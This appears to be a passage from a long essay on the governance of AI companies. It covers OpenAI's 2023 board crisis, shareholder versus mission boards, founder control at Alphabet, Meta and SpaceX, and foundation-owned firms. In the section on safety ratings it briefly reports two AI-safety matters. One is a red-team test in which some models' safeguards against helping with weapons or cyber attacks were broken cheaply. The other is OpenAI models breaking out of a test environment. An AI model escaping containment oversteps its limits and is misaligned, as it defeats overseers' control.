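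Altman denied being dishonest, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He spoke of "misunderstandings", said he hadn't known of some of the accusations, and criticised how the board had removed him. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", and when told that business associates had called him a liar, he said "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

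No court has decided whether Altman misled the board, but the directors' motive depends on what they believed in November 2023. The memo, the board's statement, WilmerHale's findings and the testimony of three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him are strong evidence that the board acted because it distrusted him.

### How safety came into it

Distrust of Altman and concern about safety overlapped in at least one episode. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release, and she said "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Sutskever's memo had included what seems to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. By 2025 he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone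 through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had once thought he knew. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the release of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the directors.

These episodes do not contradict WilmerHale's findings. A director needs a view about AI risk to believe that a model is dangerous, but not to be concerned that the board cannot find out whether anyone has reviewed it. Directors of a drug company who had never heard of effective altruism would also be alarmed if their chief executive misreported what the lawyers had said about a safety check.

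Still, the mission probably made the directors less patient. McCauley said the board doubted whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". People who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to act early against a chief executive they distrust. Safety therefore probably played some part in the dismissal, even though no particular dispute about safety caused it.

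### Did the votes follow effective altruism?

Two of the six directors had ties to the movement, and both voted to dismiss Altman.

| Director | Ties to effective altruism | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Former employee of Open Philanthropy | Voted for it |
| Tasha McCauley | Board member of Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several of the movement's organisations | Voted for it |
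| Ilya Sutskever | No known role | Wrote the memo and voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo | No known role | Probably asked for the memo and voted for it |
| Sam Altman | No known role | Lost his job and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | No known role | Lost the chair and his seat; took no part in the vote |

The votes did not divide along that line, since everyone on the board voted for the dismissal except the two men it removed. A majority took four votes, so either Sutskever or D'Angelo could have stopped it by voting no, and Toner and McCauley could not have passed it by themselves. Sutskever also made the first approach.

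Toner had her own quarrel with Altman. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. According to the article that mentions the India release, Altman then misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed. Wanting to keep her seat would be a discreditable but ordinary motive for Toner's vote, and it would not explain D'Angelo's or Sutskever's.

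The best evidence for the other side comes from the weekend after the vote. Sutskever testified that Toner told her fellow directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's founder. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about each of these connections. Sutskever said he had been "very unhappy" about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner was the most supportive. Toner has publicly disputed his account of her role, according to Marketing AI Institute.

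The merger talks were unlikely to reassure investors, because directors they had not chosen were considering handing the company to a competitor whose leaders had close personal links to effective altruism. But Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first, and he said the talks were extremely brief and stopped over practical obstacles. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone had discussed a merger before the vote. The talks look more like improvisation by people who had lost control of events than like the purpose of the dismissal. D'Angelo, who had no known role in effective altruism, did not oppose the merger either.

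Sutskever also remembered Toner's remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, and thought she had put it more directly than that. He said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. If his memory is accurate, the directors differed about how much of OpenAI they were willing to lose. Beliefs about AI may therefore explain the board's behavior over the weekend better than its vote on Friday.

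### The case against the board's practice

Many professional board advisers were more interested in the directors' competence than in their beliefs. Their commentary amounts to a third view of the crisis, that the board used its power badly rather than having too much or too little of it.

WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without giving key stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had the legal discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not oblige them to. The finding about the inquiry fits poorly with the board's claim to have followed a "deliberative review process". Sutskever had suggested in his memo that the directors talk to particular colleagues, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

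The board's small size made all this worse. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on the boards of more than 25 Silicon Valley companies, told MacLellan that companies do better with larger boards and a mix of experience. Directors need to know how to handle big partners, employees and conflicts of interest, none of which requires expertise in AI. *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, an article by governance specialists in INSEAD Knowledge, similarly complained that the board had lost three members it seemed unable to replace and lacked people with enough corporate standing to deal with Microsoft.

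They also thought somebody had "set up" the board "to fail", probably the three founders who sat on it. The founders were drifting apart, and the outside directors had to choose between them. They argued that the outside directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit and ended up overseeing a business as well. This is true of D'Angelo and McCauley, who joined in 2018, but not of Toner, who joined two years after OpenAI created the for-profit company.

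The directors had also barely prepared for what would follow. They announced that they expected "a seamless transition" under Murati, but she asked them to justify their decision and wanted Altman back. By Sunday they needed another interim chief executive, and Shear accepted after a few hours' thought. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", a surprising misjudgement from someone who had worked with them for eight years. If the board had settled on a willing successor and asked a few senior people how the staff would react, it might have discovered the problem before the vote.

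The directors had a reason for some of the secrecy, because Altman had powerful allies and a warning to Microsoft or Brockman might have reached him within minutes. Governance experts were shocked that Brockman, the chairman, knew nothing, but Sutskever had written a critical memo about him too. The board's silence after the announcement is much harder to defend, since it no longer needed to surprise Altman. The directors may have wanted to shield Murati, who had supplied the screenshots and was now running the company. But they could have described the launch of ChatGPT without relying on her, since they knew about it first-hand.

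Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that the directors may have made the right call but undermined their own goals by handling it poorly. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by three corporate governance specialists, is compatible with that judgement. It says that serious doubts about a chief executive's candour could justify dismissal. It also says that boards should have the courage to reverse decisions based on mistaken impressions or bad information, but that a board that reverses mainly because of outside pressure will almost always lose credibility. Second-hand evidence might have given OpenAI's directors a respectable reason to reopen the question, but they instead gave way when the staff threatened to leave.

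David Schizer, a scholar of nonprofits, gave the board's decision more support, though only conditionally. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also said a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. He could say what a nonprofit board should do if the accusations were true, but not whether they were true.

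Schizer also criticised OpenAI's board for being too passive. He testified that when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer said the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more. Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000 by then, and the jury never ruled on the point. But his criticism fits the directors' testimony that they had known for a year how little Altman told them.

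The directors could have done much that year without dismissing him. In March 2024 the new board adopted governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more committees. None of this required a change in who controlled OpenAI, so the old board could have done the same after the launch of ChatGPT. A hotline might have brought it evidence from people other than Murati.

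Some of the governance specialists thought better practice would not have been enough. *The OpenAI Governance Crisis* (Bonime-Blanc, 2024), written for the National Association of Corporate Directors, called the mixture of for-profit and nonprofit missions "confusing" and "ultimately combustible". Bonime-Blanc wanted OpenAI to choose one mission or copy an arrangement such as Mozilla's, in which a nonprofit foundation owns a business. The specialists at INSEAD would have given the for-profit company its own board and its own mission. Both proposals would change the structure, but neither requires investors to choose the nonprofit's directors.

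### Would shareholders have chosen a better-run board?

Shareholders with the right to appoint directors would probably have filled the vacancies on OpenAI's board, because a seat was valuable in 2023. They would probably also have chosen people who had dismissed a chief executive before. Microsoft would have known about Sam Altman's dismissal in advance, as Satya Nadella thought it should have.

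It is less clear that directors elected by shareholders would have investigated more carefully. They can also trust one colleague's screenshots too readily, or decide that the chief executive is too dangerous to warn. Boards of ordinary companies also neglect succession planning, particularly when a founder seems irreplaceable.

Elected directors would have had to explain themselves to the shareholders who elected them, which is an advantage. But it was the employees' reaction that defeated OpenAI's board, and employees would have had few votes or none. A private briefing for investors would have told employees nothing. To avoid leaving them uninformed, a board has to recognise that it needs their cooperation, and election by shareholders draws its attention to shareholders.

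Shareholder governance might also have prevented the bungled dismissal by deterring Sutskever from acting against Altman. Sutskever acted only when he thought most of the directors were not Altman's friends. Investors admired Altman, so if their nominees had filled the board, Sutskever might have waited forever. That would have avoided every procedural error, but it would have been an improvement only if Altman was telling the truth.

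A mission board could have corrected each of these faults without giving investors a vote, by filling its seats, hiring a lawyer to test the memo, finding a successor and telling the staff what it knew. The errors are therefore a poor argument for changing who elects the directors. They do count against letting a board choose its own members with nobody checking whether they can do the job, since OpenAI's directors left three seats empty for months and no outsider could make them fill one.

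### What depends on the motive

This evidence seriously weakens the claim that effective altruism caused the crisis. A scientist with no known role in the movement started the process, a technology executive with no known role in it probably asked for the memo, and the board could not have acted without their votes. Toner's remark and the talks with Anthropic are evidence for a narrower worry about what directors will sacrifice once a crisis has begun. Anyone appointing directors to a mission board would be sensible to ask candidates about this.

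Fried and Reiter's complaint about accountability doesn't depend on the directors' motive. Whether the directors acted from doctrine, distrust or dislike, investors could not have stopped or replaced them. The testimony strengthens the complaint in one respect, because the directors relied on accusations they had not checked and nobody outside the board could make them check.

Distrust of a chief executive is also more serious for a board that oversees a mission than for an ordinary one. Directors who represent investors can still check sales and cash when a chief executive is evasive, but OpenAI's directors depended on managers to tell them which models had passed review. A board in that position needs information that doesn't come through the chief executive it may one day have to dismiss.

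## Would directors answerable to shareholders have been safer, and for whom?

Even a well-informed board has to decide whose losses to count. People who call shareholder governance safer tend to switch between two meanings of the word. They may mean that nobody can throw away the value of investors' shares, or that the company is less likely to harm members of the public who own none.

Directors chosen by OpenAI's investors would almost certainly have been safer for those investors in November 2023. They might still have dismissed Sam Altman, but they are very unlikely to have let the company come so close to losing its staff. Whether everyone else would have been safer depends on how much harm the company could do and who would have to pay for it.

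### An example with invented figures

Suppose a company worth $80 billion is working on a project that adds a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing the world $100 trillion, roughly a year of global economic output. The directors can stop the project, but doing so would ruin the company. These figures are invented, although $80 billion is close to OpenAI's valuation during the crisis.

The expected loss to the public, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is $100 billion. A mission director who counts everyone's losses stops the project because that exceeds the company's $80 billion value. A director answerable to investors continues, because they can lose at most their $80 billion, which makes their expected loss from the catastrophe only $80 million.

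The investors' director would pay for a $50 million safeguard that removed the risk, and would go as high as $80 million. The public would gain from any safeguard costing less than $100 billion, which is 1,250 times as much. If closing the company were the only way to remove the risk, the investors' director would keep it open unless disaster were certain, because staying open would give the owners some chance of keeping their investment.

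If the true chance is instead 0.01%, the expected public loss is $10 billion, and the mission director has destroyed $80 billion to avoid it, a net loss of $70 billion. Stopping is right only if the chance is above 0.08%. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely, and sensible experts could easily differ by a factor of ten. The investors' director gets this case right, but would have made the same choice if the chance had been 10%.

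Weiss distinguishes conflict problems, in which managers put something else ahead of safety, from competence problems, in which they sincerely try to be safe and get it wrong. Better information about the risk to the public would help the mission director, who has a competence problem, but it won't fix the investors' director's conflict problem. OpenAI's directors relied on accusations they had not checked, so this kind of mistake is a real danger for a mission board. A mission director can also make the opposite mistake, trusting a reassuring estimate and letting a dangerous project continue.

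The example favours the investors if the project would also bring users $50 billion of benefits that the company can't charge for. Stopping it would then cost $130 billion, which is too much to justify even at a 0.1% risk. This is a stronger version of Khosla's point about free doctors and tutors.

The other change is to add a rival that might take up the same project, in which case closing this one would prevent no harm. If the chance of that is above 20%, stopping prevents less than $80 billion of expected harm, and a mission director should carry on. Fried and Reiter think rivals without safeguards would quickly step in. If so, a sincere mission board in a crowded market will often act just like a board that has given in to its investors.

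Shareholders are also members of the public, but their share of a public loss can be much smaller than their stake in the company. Suppose a project has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 trillion loss. Shared among eight billion people, that loss would be $12,500 each, or an expected loss of $12.50. Somebody with $10,000 of shares in the company would lose all of it if the directors stopped the project. A pension fund that owns part of nearly every large company would lose more in a catastrophe, so it has more reason to want caution.

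### What liability and regulation would change

The investors can lose at most $80 billion because limited liability means shareholders don't have to pay their company's debts from their own assets. If the company does more harm than it can pay for, its victims bear the remaining losses.

Below that limit, liability law can give investors a strong reason to prevent accidents. Suppose the project also carries a 1% chance of a $20 billion accident. If the victims cannot sue, the investors' director has no financial reason to care about the expected harm of $200 million. If they can sue and win, the company will have to pay for all the harm, so the director will approve any precaution that would prevent the accident for less than $200 million. But liability for the $100 trillion catastrophe would not affect the director's decisions, because the investors would already have lost everything they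 had in the company.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has been sued over the smaller kind of harm. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on the company for misleading people about the safety of its platforms while sexual predators were targeting children there. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on corporate responsibility, cited the verdict and more than 2,000 pending cases when it urged other shareholders to back a proposal from investors with over $800 million of Meta stock. Those investors wanted a report on whether the company could link executives' pay to child safety. The lawsuits had given shareholders a financial reason to ask for more safety. The campaign is good evidence for shareholder governance where victims can identify the harm and take the company to court.

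A regulator could forbid a project or require a safeguard before anybody is hurt, even when the possible harm far exceeds the company's value. Such a rule would also bind rivals. But officials would have to estimate the same probability as the mission director, and could be wrong by the same factor of ten. A mistaken ban would stop the project at every company.

If the law were good enough, a director committed to the mission and one answerable to investors would make the same choice. Who elects the board therefore matters most for dangers the law has not yet dealt with.

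Ordinary company law allows a director elected by investors to consider those dangers. Weiss argues that directors of Delaware companies can give weight to safety if they can plausibly say it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. An elected board can therefore be cautious, though shareholders can replace it.

### Who holds the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

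At three of OpenAI's biggest American competitors, outside shareholders do not have that power. Each has the kind of dominant founder Khosla praised, and each keeps its founders in charge by giving some shares ten times as many votes as others or through an equivalent arrangement.

Alphabet owns Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes in April 2026. BlackRock, the largest outside investor listed, held 2.5%. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder and held less than 1%. Page and Brin's combined 52.7% was enough to replace the board and have Pichai dismissed. The other shareholders could do this only if Page or Brin voted with them.

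Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, holds more than 61% of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal published as PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) calls him the company's "largest and controlling shareholder". The directors could legally dismiss him, since Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, but he could then elect different directors. The child-safety proposal also could not pass without his votes, and the board recommended rejecting it, saying existing practices were enough.

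Marc Andreessen, who cheered for accelerationism during the OpenAI crisis, is a director of Meta. He sits on the committee that advises the board on balancing growth against risk, but a different committee oversees whether Meta's generative AI products comply with the law.

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has owned his AI company, xAI, since February 2026. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its public offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He also controls the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. SpaceX told prospective investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that holders of those shares would elect most of the board.

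SpaceX went further than Alphabet or Meta in protecting its chief executive. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk from his posts, so the public shareholders could not remove him even if they all agreed. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) quotes Columbia Law School professor Dorothy Lund as saying the provisions would "essentially eliminate investor input into the company".

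| Company | AI developer it owns or runs | Founders' share of the votes | Could outside shareholders remove the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% | Only with the support of Page or Brin |
| Meta | Meta's own AI division | Zuckerberg, more than 61% | No |
| SpaceX | xAI | Musk, 85.1% before the share offering | No |

Investors who wanted an alternative to OpenAI's board could therefore find founder control at these companies, but not the shareholder governance that the accountability reading supports. By Fried and Reiter's test, Musk is at least as unaccountable as the directors who fired Altman.

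Unlike OpenAI's outside directors, founders have enormous sums at stake. That gives them a strong reason to protect the company, which should reassure other investors to some extent. It does much less for the public, because a founder's financial losses are also limited to the value of the shares.

Alphabet's pay decisions illustrate which losses a conventional board watches for. In March 2026 the company gave its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a new share award. Part of it depends on Alphabet's returns to shareholders compared with those of other large companies, and other parts depend on the value of its driverless-car and drone-delivery businesses. Alphabet also reviewed its pay programmes for risk and concluded that they were unlikely to have "a material adverse effect on the company". American securities rules direct listed companies to consider that question, so asking it doesn't suggest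 that Alphabet was unusually careless. But under that test, harm to outsiders counts only if it would also hurt the company.

### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Musk's company xAI once had a formal duty to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that it became a Nevada public benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after its incorporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. xAI's stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment".

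In May 2024 xAI quietly ended its status as a benefit corporation. From November 2024 until at least May 2025, it still described itself as one in the lawsuit against OpenAI, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

A duty to serve a public purpose offers little protection if the people it restrains can remove it whenever they like. OpenAI needed the cooperation of two attorneys general to change its structure, and they made it keep the nonprofit in control. xAI, by contrast, dropped its public purpose without most outsiders noticing.

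### Safety ratings by type of control

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has published the broadest recent comparison of companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they liked. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

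Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with mission boards, came first and second. Anthropic is a mixed case because its founders also hold special votes, but a trust whose members own no stake in the company can choose most of its directors.

The experts graded, among other things, whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Companies with mission boards do better on this by definition, so counting it as evidence for mission boards would be circular. The last column below therefore excludes the whole governance area and averages the other five letter grades. These averages are approximate because the published letters are rounded.

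| Company | Type of control | Overall score | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission trust, with special votes for founders | 2.66 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | Mission board | 2.28 | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Founder control | 2.01 | 2.0 |
| Meta | Founder control | 1.32 | 1.0 |
| xAI | Founder control | 0.65 | 0.5 |

The order stays the same, so the circular indicator doesn't explain the ranking. But OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears, and the two received the same grade for current harms. Google DeepMind and xAI, both under founder control, differ far more from each other than Google DeepMind does from either company with a mission board.

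The other four companies were Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, with scores between 0.33 and 0.88. The index lists them only as for-profit companies and does not establish who controls them, so they add little to this comparison. Microsoft, whose shares carry equal votes, was not among the nine.

The scores also depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal, so a careful company that kept quiet would probably score worse than it deserved. The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor safety from poor transparency, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Only five companies answered the questionnaire, and answering it was one of the indicators. xAI had responded to earlier editions but not to this one.

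A test of actual products is more persuasive on this point. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and estimated what reliable success would cost an attacker. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

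These results differ clearly between companies with mission boards and companies controlled by their founders, and no company could improve them by publishing a better policy. But they cover only deliberate misuse by outsiders, and a model that resists attackers might still behave dangerously on its own.

### What went wrong under mission boards

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The institute had stopped collecting evidence by then, so the incident did not affect OpenAI's score. OpenAI's mission board had not made the company's testing secure, but directors seldom supervise test environments, and the incident doesn't show that a board elected by shareholders would have done better. OpenAI's disclosure also makes comparison harder, because a company that keeps such failures secret will look safer than one that reports them.

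Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy counts more heavily against mission boards, because the company made it deliberately. The policy sets out the precautions Anthropic will take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough, but version 3.0 promised only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. An expert who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

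OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The retreat happened under both mission boards and founder control, so it supports the view that self-regulation is unreliable more strongly than either side of the argument about shareholders.

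Anthropic's change also fits the example with a rival, since a sincere mission director should be unwilling to stop alone if others will carry on. But a director who had given in to investors would offer the same explanation. That explanation would be easier to believe if the company worked hard for rules that bound its competitors too. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But none has promised to move first, and their proposals leave open what would trigger a pause and who would decide when it ended.

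The institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A mission board exists to permit such sacrifices of revenue, though it is unclear how much Anthropic's trust influenced the decision. The experts also criticised the company's remaining military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had earlier banned military uses and then reversed the ban.

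Knowing who formally controls a company also doesn't help much in working out who can stop a particular release. At OpenAI, executives can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group, although a committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety across the company. The experts could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found that Meta's safety framework gave its board no power over such decisions, and that xAI had not defined who made them. OpenAI's arrangement is better than xAI's, but it still leaves a lot to the managers the board is supposed to supervise.

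### Why so few companies cannot show cause

Even perfect ratings would cover only two American companies with mission boards and three under founder control. If those five were ranked at random, the two with mission boards would take the top two places one time in ten. In FAR.AI's test of four models, the same division would appear by chance one time in six. Neither result is strong evidence, and they aren't independent, since both concern largely the same companies.

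Apart from luck, the founders' concern about safety could explain the better score. People who worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to set up a mission board, and also more likely to hire safety researchers and test their models carefully, so the board itself might contribute nothing. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and took many of its ideas with them, so the two companies with mission boards are not really separate cases. The companies under founder control also differ in age, wealth and line of business. Google, for example, had been running large research laboratories for years before Musk founded xAI.

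The scores have also changed while the type of control stayed the same. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth under Zuckerberg, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh under Musk. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C with its nonprofit still in charge. Something other than whether a mission board or a founder is in control must explain those changes, possibly new management, new laws or better paperwork.

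Better evidence would come from a company that changed who controlled it while keeping much the same staff and products. xAI's loss of benefit status does not provide that evidence, because Musk was in charge before and after, and the institute did not publish its first index until December 2024, seven months after the change.

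## How firms controlled by foundations and trusts have fared

There are too few American AI companies to show whether mission boards work, but nonprofits have controlled companies in other industries for far longer. A foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg for nearly 150 years, and foundations or trusts also control the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the chocolate maker Hershey and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. If nonprofit control were inherently unsound, as Ben Thompson suggested in his verdict on OpenAI, it should have hurt these companies.

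Many foundation-controlled firms have the features that Fried and Reiter object to in mission guardians. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) thought it striking that so many well-established and highly successful companies had self-appointing boards. The directors' pay does not depend on the company's profits, and only the directors themselves can remove or replace them.

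### How a foundation controls a company

A founder usually creates such a company by giving shares to a foundation, a legal body that has no owners. In an article for the Carlsberg Foundation, Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, writes that the founder's descendants cannot inherit the shares or divide them up, and that the foundation's board must serve the purpose in its charter. That purpose often combines the company's long-term development with gifts to good causes. The foundation uses its votes to choose the company's directors, collects dividends like any other shareholder, and gives the money away.

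The company can still sell shares to the public, because the foundation can hold shares with extra votes. The Hershey figures below come from Klick and Sitkoff (2008), *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, and the other figures come from Eldar and Ørberg (2026), *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*.

| Company | Who holds most of the votes | Who receives the nonprofit's share of profits | Shares traded publicly? |
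|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | Novo Nordisk Foundation, 77% | The same foundation, 28% | Yes |
| Hershey (chocolate) | Milton Hershey School Trust, over 75% | The same trust, about 30% | Yes |
| Carlsberg (beer) | Carlsberg Foundation, 76% | The same foundation, 29% | Yes |
| Bosch (engineering) | A separate trustee company, 93% | Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, 94% | No |
| Patagonia (clothing) | Patagonia Purpose Trust, 100% | Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit, 98% | No |
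| Mozilla (Firefox) | Mozilla Foundation, 100% | The same foundation, 100% | No |

When Novo Nordisk gives up a dollar of profit, its foundation loses 28 cents it could have spent on grants. The foundation's board members lose nothing personally, which is why economists expected companies controlled by foundations to do badly.

### Novo Nordisk refuses to sell

The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research and humanitarian work. In 2024 it received about $0.8 billion in dividends from the drug company Novo Nordisk and other investments, and made about $1.2 billion in grants.

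Drug companies were merging worldwide in the 1990s and 2000s. Novo Nordisk was struggling to develop new diabetes drugs and losing customers to competitors such as Sanofi. It considered mergers with Bayer, Johnson & Johnson, Genentech and others, any of which might have ended the foundation's control. Eldar and Ørberg write that the foundation's board opposed a sale without clear evidence that it would leave the foundation significantly better off. The company instead persisted with GLP-1 drugs, a new kind of diabetes and obesity medicine, while Roche, Eli Lilly and others abandoned similar projects because of severe side effects. The drugs made Novo Nordisk Europe's largest pharmaceutical company.

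This is good evidence that a nonprofit owner can support an expensive risk for a long time. But it was a single gamble, and it is famous because it succeeded. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, also controlled a drug company that needed money to compete, but it chose to sell its stake. The last shares went to Glaxo in March 1995. The trust spread the proceeds across many investments and is now one of Europe's largest nonprofits.

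Novo Nordisk's market value fell substantially in 2024, and in May 2025 the company dismissed its chief executive. Unlike OpenAI, it did not come close to losing its staff, so a company under nonprofit control can evidently dismiss its leader without endangering itself.

### Hershey tries to sell

The Hershey case is less favorable to trust control. The Milton Hershey School Trust funds a boarding school that, when Klick and Sitkoff wrote, served about 1,700 children from poor families. The trust was worth $8.8 billion, more than half of it in Hershey shares, so a bad decade for the chocolate business could have seriously hurt the school. In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell their controlling stake and invest the proceeds more widely.

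Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news that the trust controlling the company planned to sell it. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because he thought it would harm the local community. He obtained a preliminary injunction, the trustees gave up the plan, and the price dropped to $65.00.

Klick and Sitkoff measured the effect with an event study, which estimates how a share price would have moved given the rest of the market and attributes the difference, called the abnormal return, to the news. They found an abnormal return of over 25% when the trust announced the sale and nearly minus 12% after it cancelled. They calculated that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. The trust's part of that loss was roughly $850 million, which they counted as the cost of leaving a charity's assets with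 people who don't own them.

The study covers only one company, so unrelated news about Hershey could have distorted the results. Klick and Sitkoff discuss this problem and compare Hershey with its competitors. Coincidence seems unlikely to explain why the share price jumped by a quarter on the day's news, but the jump is harder to interpret. A buyer might pay extra for Hershey because it could run the company better, or because merging two chocolate makers would save money or reduce competition. Only the first reason suggests that the trust was a poor owner. The shares also ended slightly above their starting price, so investors missed a large gain but did not lose any of the value their shares had before July.

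Klick and Sitkoff give other evidence that the trust's control held Hershey back. After the Second World War, when Americans wanted more chocolate than Hershey could make, Milton Hershey's successor rationed it instead of building new factories. He worried that unstable cocoa prices might hurt the trust, so he built silos and filled them with beans. Klick and Sitkoff think this is partly why Hershey never became as international as Mars or Nestlé.

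The failed sale is hard to blame on self-appointed trustees, because the trustees wanted to sell and an elected attorney general stopped them. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, a highly critical account, reports his argument in court that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts". He was in effect protecting the town to the school's detriment. OpenAI's directors also answer to attorneys general, who, as the Hershey case shows, may enforce something other than the charity's purpose.

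### What the larger studies found

Individual cases can support almost any view of nonprofit control, so comparisons across many firms are more useful. The broadest recent one is *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025). They identified listed companies, excluding banks and utilities, in which a foundation was the largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes, and matched each with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. Their main sample had 296 companies, 97 of them foundation-owned, with data from 2001 to 2020.

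| Average | Foundation-owned | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, divided by total assets) | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Tobin's q (market value of shares plus debt, divided by total assets) | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Abnormal return over 11 days around the announcement of an acquisition | 1.4% | 0.7% |

After Schröder and Thomsen allowed for differences in size, debt, age and other factors, the gap in return on assets was between 2.4 and 2.8 percentage points. Investors reacted at least as well to acquisitions by foundation-owned companies as to acquisitions by others, even though managers whom nobody supervises closely are supposed to waste money buying other companies.

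The advantage is probably smaller than these averages suggest. The adjusted gap in Tobin's q was about 0.5, but Schröder and Thomsen estimated a gap of only 0.14 at the 75th percentile of the distribution and 0.065 at the 25th. A few companies with very high valuations must account for much of the average.

Founders of failing companies also rarely set up foundations to own them. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder can see that far ahead. But over so long a period, companies that did badly under a foundation may have closed or found another owner before 2001. Wellcome's drug company, for example, was no longer owned by a foundation by then. The difference in return on assets was no longer statistically significant among companies whose foundations had taken over within the last 45 years, a group that would include any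 AI company.

Several of the foundations studied, including Carlsberg's, Lundbeck's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research, but Schröder and Thomsen say they are not claiming that foundation ownership is inherently superior, only that it is financially competitive.

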